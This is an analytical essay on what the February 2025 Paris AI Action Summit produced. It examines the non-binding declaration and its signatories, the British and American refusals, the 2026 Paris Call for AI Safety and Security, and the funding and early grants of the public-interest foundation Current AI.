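# What the Paris AI Action Summit produced besides investment deals: the declaration, Current AI, and the initiatives on sustainability and work

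## The charge against the summit and the organisers' reply

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It ended with a non-binding declaration. Its organisers also launched a foundation for public-interest AI (datasets, models and tools for general benefit and open use) and a coalition on AI and the environment, and began work on a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. Around the same time, Macron and the European Commission presented investment plans worth hundreds of billions of euros. Many critics thought the investment had been the real business of the summit.

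### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Paris was the third summit in a series. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the dangers that might grow with them, from help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that people can no longer control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on these risks, describes the aims of the series in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI. Governments wanted scientific agreement about the risks, a forum for leading companies to present and improve their safety frameworks, and a start on cooperation between states. The Bletchley summit set up a panel to write an International AI Safety Report, and the panel presented an interim version at the second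 summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Companies also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, as Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recall in another RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

France then replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. Laura Caroli, in *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, took "action" to mean the adoption of AI. By Caroli's figures, Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Seven months before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, had observed that France was giving frontier risks a lower priority in order to promote its own vision of AI governance. On paper, India's role was more than ceremonial, since it sat on the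 steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the one on global governance.

### The money, the business day and Mistral

On the eve of the summit, Macron said on television that France would announce €109 billion of investment in AI over the next few years. He compared it with Stargate, the American project for which Donald Trump had announced $500 billion, and called it "the same ratio" for a country of France's size, Daily Sabah reported. The money was private, and most of it was for data centres. According to *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), a summary by Business France, the state agency that promotes French exports, the United Arab Emirates was to build a €50 billion campus and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield was to put €20 billion into data centres by 2030. Together these make up almost two thirds of the total, but the Emirati pledge was less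 firm than it sounds, since Reuters described financing that "could hit" €50 billion in the years ahead. Reuters' list of pledges also included more than €1.2 billion that Amazon had already promised in May 2024 at Choose France, the government's annual business summit.

The outcome of the pledges is only partly known. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*, from June 2026, reports that Brookfield was planning to raise its €20 billion pledge to €30 billion, and that the Abu Dhabi company MGX was about to choose a second French site with the public investment bank Bpifrance. SoftBank had by then promised an initial €45 billion. Investors had therefore not lost interest, but these are again plans, and they don't show how much money anyone has spent.

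Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for the European Union on 11 February. Ó hÉigeartaigh overstated this by calling it an investment fund of that size. *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Mark Scott's analysis for the Digital Forensic Research Lab, split the sum into €50 billion of public funding and €150 billion that companies said they would invest over five years. The Commission's announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), used the word "mobilise" for the full sum and described a new fund of €20 billion. The fund was for four "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and the Commission planned to draw its initial contribution from existing EU programmes. In May 2026 the OECD policy database's entry *InvestAI*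 (2026) still listed the €200 billion as a sum to be mobilised.

The summit also had an actual trade floor. On 11 February, while heads of state met at the Grand Palais, companies and investors gathered across town at Station F, a large start-up campus. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the government's press release, presented this Business Day as an integral part of the official programme, with company stands, sessions to mobilise venture capital, and meetings to encourage contracts and investment in start-ups. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris AI summit* reported thousands of entrepreneurs there and described the event as closer to TechCrunch Disrupt, a start-up conference, than to the earlier safety summits. In Rose's *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit* (2025), Rudy Lellouche, whose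 video company Aive had a stand, complained that there were a lot of words and little clarity about the help on offer.

Mistral AI, the Paris firm that many people regard as Europe's answer to OpenAI, stood out at the summit. It released a mobile app for its chatbot, Le Chat, just before the opening. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke on stage at the Grand Palais, and the list of investments included a planned Mistral computing cluster outside Paris. Macron had been open about the reason for this attention. "We are lagging behind," he told CNN in an interview that KVIA carried. According to the same report, he regularly promotes the firm's prospects.

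### Two complaints that are often merged

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, made the trade-fair charge most angrily in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. It argued that Macron turned a safety summit into "a showcase for France's tech industry", with endless promotion of Mistral, whose co-founders, according to Transformer, include Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, likened the event to a tech fair or even a festival, with a DJ closing the first day. Campos and Touzet called it "a successful fundraiser". Even lawyers who saw opportunities for business clients wrote, in Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, that Macron regarded the summit as a chance to show off France as a place to invest.

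Konstantinos Komaitis went further than Transformer in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025). He compared AI summits to the Olympic Games, which countries compete to host for the prestige although they rarely recover the cost. He argued that nobody designs such summits "to produce anything of value". His claim is also easier to test than Transformer's, because a single useful product would count against it.

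Most of these writers complain both that commerce dominated the summit and that the organisers sidelined safety. Transformer treats the second as a result of the first, and Scott's analysis is similar, with competition taking the place that safety held at Bletchley. But the two complaints rest on different evidence and matter to different people.

The argument that commerce dominated the summit rests on the programme and the money. Some of the people who press it hardest say little about frontier risk. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp run AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. Their *AI Action Summit in Paris* objected to the applause for Big Tech and to the assumption that AI must get bigger, but welcomed the new public-interest foundation, Current AI. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* expressed fear that a false sense of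 urgency about an AI race would push the public interest aside "in favor of narrow industry interests". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in that race, took almost the opposite position. He called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it had paid too little attention to the risks and to the speed of progress, and did not object that it was good for business.

The evidence that the summit sidelined safety mostly concerns where sessions were held and what was on the programme. Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh both report that discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that participating organisations had to arrange their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks, at short notice, in hotels around Paris. He writes that discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". The organisers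 had promised in the official press kit that the summit would be an opportunity to take stock of the companies' existing safety commitments, but Campos and Touzet found no such follow-up in the programme. According to Caroli, many of the companies had done what they promised in Seoul, but none of them presented its framework at the event, and they used the stage to show new products instead.

"Excised" is still too strong for the week as a whole. One of the five working groups dealt with trust in AI, and the press kit announced a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists would rehearse cyber crises. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Axios she was confident that the important discussions about safety were taking place. Critics also accused Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, of dismissing existential risk as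 science fiction. According to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), she said at the opening that it was time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". That sentence does not mention existential risk, but the critics' reading is fair, since Campos and Touzet saw banners in the main hall with the words "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

Others welcomed the change. An article from eTrade for all called the summit a success because it had moved the debate from the risks discussed at Bletchley towards innovation and the public good. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a Tech Policy Press commentator was glad that the focus on existential risk had gone, though mainly because he thought it distracted from real dangers, such as amateurs using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons.

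Whether the summit's outputs answer its critics depends on the complaint. A foundation that pays for open datasets is evidence against the view that Paris was only about business, but neither it nor a coalition on energy use addresses the worry about losing control of advanced systems. Of the four main outputs, only the declaration was of a kind that could have answered the complaint about safety.

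### The organisers' case

Bouverot made the organisers' case five days before the summit opened, at a hearing of the French National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser, and Benoît Tabaka, the head of public policy at Google France, sat beside her. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), is the most useful statement of what the organisers thought they were doing, partly because it dates from before anyone accused them of failing.

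In her opening remarks, Bouverot told the deputies that the summit would help people understand AI and try it out, and that it had "a clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She also named two "concrete initiatives" that the organisers would announce, a foundation for AI in the general interest and a coalition for sustainable AI. The foundation would support open databases and tools, and the coalition, as she described it then, would cover both work and the environment. When a deputy later asked whether France could attract money on the scale of Stargate, she replied that the summit was an occasion to promote French solutions and companies. Another deputy asked what concrete result she hoped for, and she said that the summit's purpose was too broad to reduce to a single point.

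The rest of the organisers' argument, in the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit press kit, is mostly about how widely they consulted. They wrote that more than 700 stakeholders took part in five working groups, on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. They had also consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and a steering committee from some 40 countries and international institutions had met five times. The trust group alone included more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. The work was meant to lead to "tangible action", including a large project to make access to AI more equal across the world.

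These numbers measure attendance, not how much influence the people in the groups had. Komaitis wrote that civil society organisations struggled to get tickets, and that governments met behind closed doors on the second day and alone supplied the content of the declaration. Both accounts can be true, since a working group may meet for months without having a say in the final text.

The stated purpose also shifted with the audience. A paper for the Council of the EU described the goal as delivering "the critical public goods needed to align AI with public interest". Three days after the summit closed, Business France said the main aim was to promote innovation and stimulate growth. That emphasis is to be expected from an export agency, but the summit's press kit also spends four pages on France's strengths in AI, including its plentiful nuclear electricity for data centres, before it gets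 to the summit's aims.

The organisers said commerce was one of the summit's several purposes. Bouverot had conceded before it opened that France was using it to promote French business, which is the milder version of the charge that the summit was a trade fair. The stronger version is that the summit did nothing else of substance. Whether that is true depends on how substantial the declaration, the foundation, the coalition and the observatories are.

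The committee's chair, Bruno Fuchs, had already found the right way to examine the summit's outputs. Deputies had been asking about Bloom, an open AI model that French public researchers had helped to build with some fanfare. When Bouverot confirmed that it had been developed, Fuchs asked whether it still existed. One can make dazzling announcements, he said, but what is the reality? Bouverot answered that Bloom was still available for download. Fuchs's question can be broken into five, which apply to each output as it stood in December 2026.

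1. Does it bind anyone? A signature may create a duty, or it may only record what a government was willing to say in February 2025.
2. Is there money, and has it been paid? Money is pledged when someone promises it in public, committed when they promise it formally to the recipient, and disbursed when they pay it. Summit announcements are nearly always of the first kind.
3. Is there an institution with staff? Somebody has to have the job of carrying on once the delegations have gone home.
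4. Has it delivered anything? A dataset, a measurement or a published standard would count. A further meeting would not.
5. Would it have happened without the summit? This is the hardest to answer, because hosts have every reason to save up announcements for the day and to count old ones again. Amazon's €1.2 billion may build perfectly real data centres, but Amazon had promised it nine months before anyone arrived in Paris.

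## The declaration: what it says, who signed and what it changed

The declaration does not legally bind the governments that signed it. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French presidency's press office issued on 11 February, consists of six numbered paragraphs and a list of signatories. A footnote limits it to civil rather than military uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

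### The six paragraphs

The declaration opens with a two-paragraph preamble that describes who came to Paris, invokes the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and calls for AI that respects human rights and is safe, secure and trustworthy. It also supports helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The preamble favours open AI models, but only "in compliance with countries frameworks", and accepts that each country must have "ownership" of its own strategy. With these qualifications, a government that wants to decide which models its citizens may use could comfortably sign.

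The third paragraph contains six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without too much market concentration
- AI that is good for work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- more international cooperation on governance

The drafting is careless in places. In the item on innovation, the signatories call for "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". Read literally, this means that market concentration drives recovery and development, so a comma is presumably missing after "concentration".

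Under the words "To deliver on these priorities", the declaration lists three items. The first is that founding members "have launched" a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, the initiative behind Current AI. A footnote names the nine founders as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India, so most signatories were signing a statement about what others had done. The second is that participants "have discussed" energy, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcome an observatory with the International Energy Agency. The third is that they "recognize the need" for better shared knowledge about jobs, which a network of observatories would supply.

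The fourth paragraph covers governance. The signatories recognise the need for dialogue among governments, companies and civil society, underline the need for "a global reflection", and take note of discussions in other forums. They also reaffirm a commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both UN bodies. The fifth paragraph, on "Trust and Safety", has three sentences, and the sixth lists upcoming events.

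Very few of the declaration's main verbs describe anything new. "Have launched" does, and so, more weakly, do "have discussed" and "welcoming". Most of the others are acknowledgements: the signatories twice "recognize the need" for something, and they also underline, take note and commend. On the UN bodies, they repeat a promise they had already made elsewhere. They also promise to "keep addressing" one kind of risk, to "continue the work" on transparency and to follow up at later meetings. The declaration sets no deadlines and no threshold, such as a level of computing power or a dangerous capability, that would trigger an obligation. It also doesn't require signatories to report to anyone on what they have done.

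### The EU approved the text before the summit

The declaration's text was ready days before the summit. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, held a vote by correspondence on whether the European Commission should endorse it for the Union. According to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025), the vote opened on 5 February and, after two extensions, ended at 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit. Every delegation voted in favour. The document's subject line already calls the declaration an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

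Italy voted yes, with the reservation that it would decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, which was then the most concrete part of the declaration. Its reason was that "there are not enough details about it available to date".

The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version that the Council's secretariat circulated the next day, 7 February, is almost word for word the final declaration. It still has "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. Although the summit had not yet opened, the draft already stated that participants "have discussed" AI and energy and that this discussion "has led to" the sharing of knowledge. Diplomats write most communiqués this way, and the working groups had been meeting for months. But the timing is relevant to Komaitis's complaint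 about the closed doors of the second day. The text was nearly settled by then, so any influence civil society had on the wording must have come in January or earlier.

One sentence of substance changed between 7 and 11 February. In the draft, the participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they take note of efforts and discussions instead. The mapping, a modest survey of which institutions deal with which problems, was the only piece of governance work mentioned in any version of the declaration. It probably came from the working group on global governance that India co-chaired. The mapping may have been unfinished, or a government may have disliked it, but the final declaration includes no product of the group's own.

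### Counting the signatories

Press reports gave different numbers of signatories. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 60 in its text, despite its headline. Xinhua, in China Daily's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), reported around 60 countries. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) cited the French presidency for its figure, and South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* counted 15 institutions as well as the 58 countries. The official copies also have different lists. The Prime Minister of Canada published one, which the newswire CNW (2025) carried on 12 February, and the Icelandic government has another.

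| List | States | Other signatories | Peculiarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| French presidency's copy of the AI Action Summit text | 58 numbered, 57 different | 15 organisations | Estonia twice, no Cambodia |
| Prime Minister of Canada | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | Cambodia included |
| Icelandic government | 61 | EU, African Union Commission | six additional states; no South Africa, UAE or Vatican |

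The Élysée told Reuters on the day that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so later lists should be longer. This partly explains the differences, but not why three states are missing from the Icelandic copy. The two totals of 58 match only by coincidence, because the French copy counts Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The French copy is the closest to an official list, but its errors mean it should not be treated as final, so the total can safely be given only as about 60 states.

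The organisations cause more of the confusion. The French list includes the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the research institute Inria, the university Sciences Po and the European consumers' association BEUC. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, is the only AI company on the list.

The number of states also slightly overstates the breadth of support. All 27 EU members are on the Canadian list and make up nearly half of the 58 states, and the EU is also listed separately as a signatory.

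### What China and India agreed to

China's signature was the main diplomatic achievement. France and India secured it as co-hosts, according to a Deutsche Welle report that South Asia Times quoted. It made the declaration more than a statement by Western allies and put China on record in favour of AI based on human rights, a phrase that Xinhua repeated in its report.

In practice China gave up nothing. It did not agree to let anyone inspect its models, to hold back any system, or to share information about accidents. The qualification about "countries frameworks" leaves its rules on AI content unchanged. China is also not a founder of the public-interest platform, so it did not promise it money or data. It did gain something small, because the signatories list the 2025 World AI Conference, the annual event in Shanghai, among the next "milestones".

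India had more at stake as co-chair and as one of the platform's nine founders. But the declaration does not specify what a founder must contribute, and it does not mention the next summit in the series, which India was to host.

### The two refusals

Neither Britain nor the United States signed, and their reasons differed, though some reports treated them as the same. AL24 News, for example, wrote that both countries had cited national interests and regulation.

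Britain refused to sign the declaration. A government spokesperson said it lacked practical substance on global governance, HCAMag reported, and the government also thought it did not properly address the harder questions of national security. The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign initiatives in its "national interest", but that it was joining other initiatives and would keep working with France. Britain may have had other reasons for refusing, but the wording supports its criticisms of the text. The signatories used the verbs "recognise", "underline" and "take note" on governance, and included nothing on national security.

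The United States gave Reuters no immediate explanation for not signing, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech at the summit against regulating AI too heavily. South Asia Times likewise reported an American objection to "excessive regulation". This objection fits the declaration badly, because the declaration regulates nothing. The administration may well have disliked the references to sustainability, gender equality or the UN, but its objection to regulation makes more sense as one to European policy in general, which the declaration gave it a convenient occasion to express.

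Britain and the United States therefore refused to sign for opposing reasons. More content on governance and security would have partly met the British complaint, but would hardly have persuaded the Americans to sign.

### Is safety really missing?

Critics of the declaration mostly sided with Britain, though for their own reasons. Examples include Amodei's "missed opportunity" comment and the headline of Davies' report for Euronews. CeSIA, a French centre that works on major risks from AI, later concluded in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* that the summit had brought no significant advance in international coordination on risks.

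The words "safe" and "safety" occur six times in the declaration, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, so the bluntest form of the criticism, that safety is absent, is false. The signatories write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on safety.

A stronger criticism is that the signatories promise to address only one danger, AI's effect on "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. They do not mention frontier models, cyberattacks, biological weapons or the loss of human control. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, by contrast, which the United States, Britain and China all signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris signatories also only "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made at the earlier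 summits. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, so the declaration was the obvious place to record which companies had produced them, but it doesn't include this.

Its defenders instead judged the declaration by the breadth of its support. Bletchley's declaration had the backing of 28 countries, and the Paris one had about twice as many, including seven African states on the Canadian list. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presented it as building on Bletchley and Seoul, and stressed an inclusive approach involving governments, companies and civil society. Countries that do not build frontier models have good reason to care more about access, languages and jobs than about testing models in California, and the six priorities reflect that.

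The declaration is fair evidence that the summit was about more than business, but it offers less to people who worry about dangerous models. The organisers got about twice as many signatures as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration had, but for a text that asks less, and they lost the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A broad agreement is useful when the parties can build on it later, so the declaration's value depends largely on what they did next.

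### The UN bodies and New Delhi

The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue are the closest things in the declaration to governance institutions. The UN General Assembly established both by resolution in August 2025, but the plan for them did not originate in Paris. UN members had already agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the Paris signatories acknowledge this by writing that they "reaffirmed" the commitment. At most, the summit kept up some pressure during the negotiations.

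The next summit's declaration was similar in style. Delegations from more than 80 countries met in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised their final text around seven "chakras", or pillars, including the democratisation of AI resources and safe AI. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") criticised the text for imposing no constraints. Macron spoke at the summit on 19 February. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) reports that he concentrated on cooperation between France and India and on India's digital payments and public infrastructure, and that he looked back on the year since the two countries co-hosted the Paris summit.

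By the autumn of 2026 diplomats were again discussing the dangers of advanced models, but France did not join in at first. On 21 September leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed. Two days later the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. The French foreign minister discussed it with the journal Le Grand Continent in Puel (2026), *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*.

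### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron then gathered signatures for his own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It came out of a meeting he hosted at the Élysée on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many of them by video, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Banners at Macron's summit had read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", but he now spoke of "real risks to our collective security".

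The number of signatories is again unclear. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Call remains open to new endorsements, according to a note on the page. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting, but does not mention a signature. If Britain did sign, that is consistent with what it asked for in 2025, since the new text contains far more on risk.

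The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. According to Stanciuc, China, Google and Meta did not sign either. India, co-chair of the 2025 summit, is on neither list.

The Call explicitly covers subjects that the 2025 declaration omitted. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers commit to disclosing their models' known risks and building mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. Outsiders could at least check whether a company has a shutdown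 mechanism or a government has a whistleblower channel, whereas they could not check a promise to "keep addressing" something.

The Call still leaves plenty of room for discretion. Developers are to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now admits few outside testers could argue that it already complies. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Like the 2025 declaration, the Call contains no deadline or penalty. Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk either, and reported CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth. By November 2026 critics had moved from asking governments to name the dangers, as they had in 2025, to asking who would enforce the promises.

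The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) shows little trace of the 2025 declaration. The French hosts and their co-signatories list earlier efforts that laid the groundwork for the call, but the AI Action Summit is not among them. They credit the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments at Seoul, a G7 meeting at Evian, the Security Council session and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably the September appeal that France had declined to sign.

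## Current AI: the public-interest foundation and its $400 million

The Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, one item in the declaration, already had financial backing. It was meant to support existing public and private projects, reduce fragmentation between them, and help with data, models, auditing, computing power and finance. The signatories did not name an organisation to run it, but in practice Current AI took on the work. Its backers launched the foundation on the second day of the summit with $400 million in pledges and a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

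### The founder and the organisation

According to *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025), Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, was then also chief executive of the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. Both the AI Collaborative and the French government became core funders. His posts probably help explain why Current AI had a budget on its first day, but they also meant that he represented the host, a donor and the recipient at the same time.

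It is less clear what kind of organization he founded. The launch release, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), calls it a "partnership" and names no legal form or board. Kahn called it a foundation, and The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, from July 2026, calls it a nonprofit. In social media posts, Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May and said in July that it was looking for its first chief executive. Ayah Bdeir has led it since January 2026. She previously ran AI strategy at Mozilla, the group behind the Firefox browser, and founded littleBits, an education-hardware company.

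The release sets out three areas of work:

- data: wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education
- openness: open standards and tools that keep AI accessible and adaptable
- accountability: ways to make AI systems transparent, audit them and involve the public

Tisné told Kahn that data, not computing power, was the bottleneck for public-interest AI. Much of the data needed to build a model for cancer research, for example, isn't on the internet, and governments often hold it in forms that outsiders can't easily use. He also wanted to fund small models with specific purposes, which use less energy and are easier to deploy safely. Macron treated the foundation partly as industrial policy. In the release, he promised partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power" and said that this would help develop "our own AI ecosystems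 in France and Europe".

The plan has since grown well beyond paying for datasets. Granted AI, a directory of grants, describes a programme called Build that runs from hardware to applications, and Bdeir speaks of a "public option" for AI that anyone could use for free, like the World Wide Web. Whether the budget is large enough is therefore a more serious question than it was in 2025.

### Who promised the money

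The release lists seven core partners: the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the MacArthur, Patrick J. McGovern and Ford foundations. A second group, the "supporters", includes Hugging Face, Sakana AI and the grocery delivery firm Instacart. Kahn inferred from the label that the supporters had promised less than the core partners.

France promised €100 million, according to The Next Web, or $100 million, according to other reports. The two amounts were nearly equal at the February 2025 exchange rate, and either is about a quarter of the total. The release does not include a breakdown of the remaining $300 million, and the MacArthur Foundation, a founding partner, also gave only the total in its announcement.

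The states involved are harder to identify, and sources differ on how many there are. Current AI wrote in the release that eight governments had committed to supporting it, and listed nine "country partners" including France. It counted ten governments in another version of the same text. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported nine and then named ten. The counts probably differ because there are two lists of nine. Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia are on both. The declaration's list of founders adds India and the release's list adds Switzerland, which makes ten states in all.

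The listed governments did not necessarily commit money. According to the release, they pledged "to advance inclusive AI development" and to promote cooperation, which they can do without paying anything. The release attributes part of the $400 million to "other leading governments", so France was probably not the only state to contribute, but it gives no amount for any of the others. France is therefore the only state with a known financial pledge, and the other nine are better described as political supporters, at least until one of them publishes a figure.

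Some of them have helped in other ways. An Indian government unit co-developed Current AI's first device, and Swiss public institutions built the model its chatbot uses. These contributions didn't require a cash pledge. Neither country was on both founding lists.

### From pledge to payment

Current AI had $400 million in pledges in February 2025. In July 2025 it described itself as "backed by over $400 million", and a year later The Next Web reported that commitments topped $400 million. The public total had barely changed in seventeen months, more than a quarter of the five-year period, and was still about 16% of the $2.5 billion target.

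The word "commitments" may also make the funding sound firmer than it is. It could refer to formal promises that funders have made to the organisation since the summit, or just to the original pledges. The Next Web does not specify which, and gives no figure for how much money Current AI has received.

Current AI gave its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch. Four organisations received a total of $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the $400 million.

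This percentage understates the spending because it leaves out salaries, the two products, the agreement with Sakana AI and any grants since July 2026. But even if all of these had cost ten times as much as the grants, Current AI would have spent about $35 million, or less than 9% of the commitments. Current AI has had enough money to start work, but it had very probably not spent most of the committed money by the summer of 2026.

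The pace would be easier to defend if the $400 million were an endowment, but it probably isn't. Kahn and the Partnership on AI, whose members include large AI companies, both called it an "initial endowment", which strictly means capital that a foundation invests so that it can fund itself largely from the returns. At 5% a year, roughly what American private foundations must distribute, $400 million would support spending of about $20 million annually, and a first round of $3.2 million would look slow but not absurd. However, the release calls the sum an investment, not an endowment, and a body that wants to build a public alternative to commercial AI within a few years would be unlikely to lock its capital away.

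Other funders have moved faster. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes a pooled fund of philanthropies that gave $8 million in its first round in May 2026 and set aside $10 million more for an open call. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's charitable arm announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in October 2026. That round was almost sixteen times the size of Current AI's. Current AI has so far made a few larger grants, which average $800,000 against around $300,000 for the OpenAI Foundation's.

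Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, roughly 280 times the $400 million originally pledged to Current AI. The ratio fairly reflects the relative size of the two announcements in the week of the summit, but it is a poor guide to the French government's priorities, because Macron could not have redirected investors' money to a charity. The state's own €100 million contribution is better evidence of what France was prepared to give.

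### The first four grants

The recipients work in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. According to The Next Web, their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory in the Amazon, and tools for auditing AI systems. These projects cover data and accountability, two of the three areas in the launch release.

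Bdeir began with languages because English dominates the big models and half of the languages spoken today are at risk of dying out. She also objects that, for some Indigenous languages, companies use missionaries' translations of the Bible as training data before the communities have agreed. Current AI therefore asks its grantees to address who owns the data, though she admits that none of them has fully answered the question.

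The African datasets may not have needed Current AI, because companies already pay for similar work. LINGUA Africa, which Microsoft set up with the Gates Foundation, Google's charity Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, supports 26 projects in more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. A funder that insists on community control may still produce better or fairer data than Microsoft's programme does. The case for Current AI's support is stronger for the Amazonian tools, since no company has an obvious commercial reason to pay for data that never leaves the forest.

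Current AI's selection of grantees is also a weak point for a body that promotes accountability. Granted AI found no open calls for 2026 on Current AI's website, and no grant sizes, eligibility criteria or deadlines. An organisation in Chile or Nigeria, both founding states, would struggle to find out how to apply, though a young funder can have good reasons to pick its first grantees by invitation.

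### Suno Sutra and Alpha Chat

Suno Sutra is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI developed it with BHASHINI, the Indian government's language unit, and they presented it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It is meant for people like the farmer in The Next Web's example, who photographs a dying plant and wants to look it up but does not speak English. The speech and language software runs on the device itself, so the data can stay with the user.

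The device is open source, and its makers never meant it to be a finished consumer product. NewsX's *BHASHINI launches VYOMA challenge to build offline AI solutions in Indian languages* calls it a "reference device", meaning a design that others can copy and adapt. The VYOMA challenge is a competition to build on that design. It is the best sign so far that anything Current AI has made is leading to further work, although the organiser, BHASHINI, helped to design the device. It would be much better evidence if independent firms entered and sold what they built, and a count of farmers using the device would be better still.

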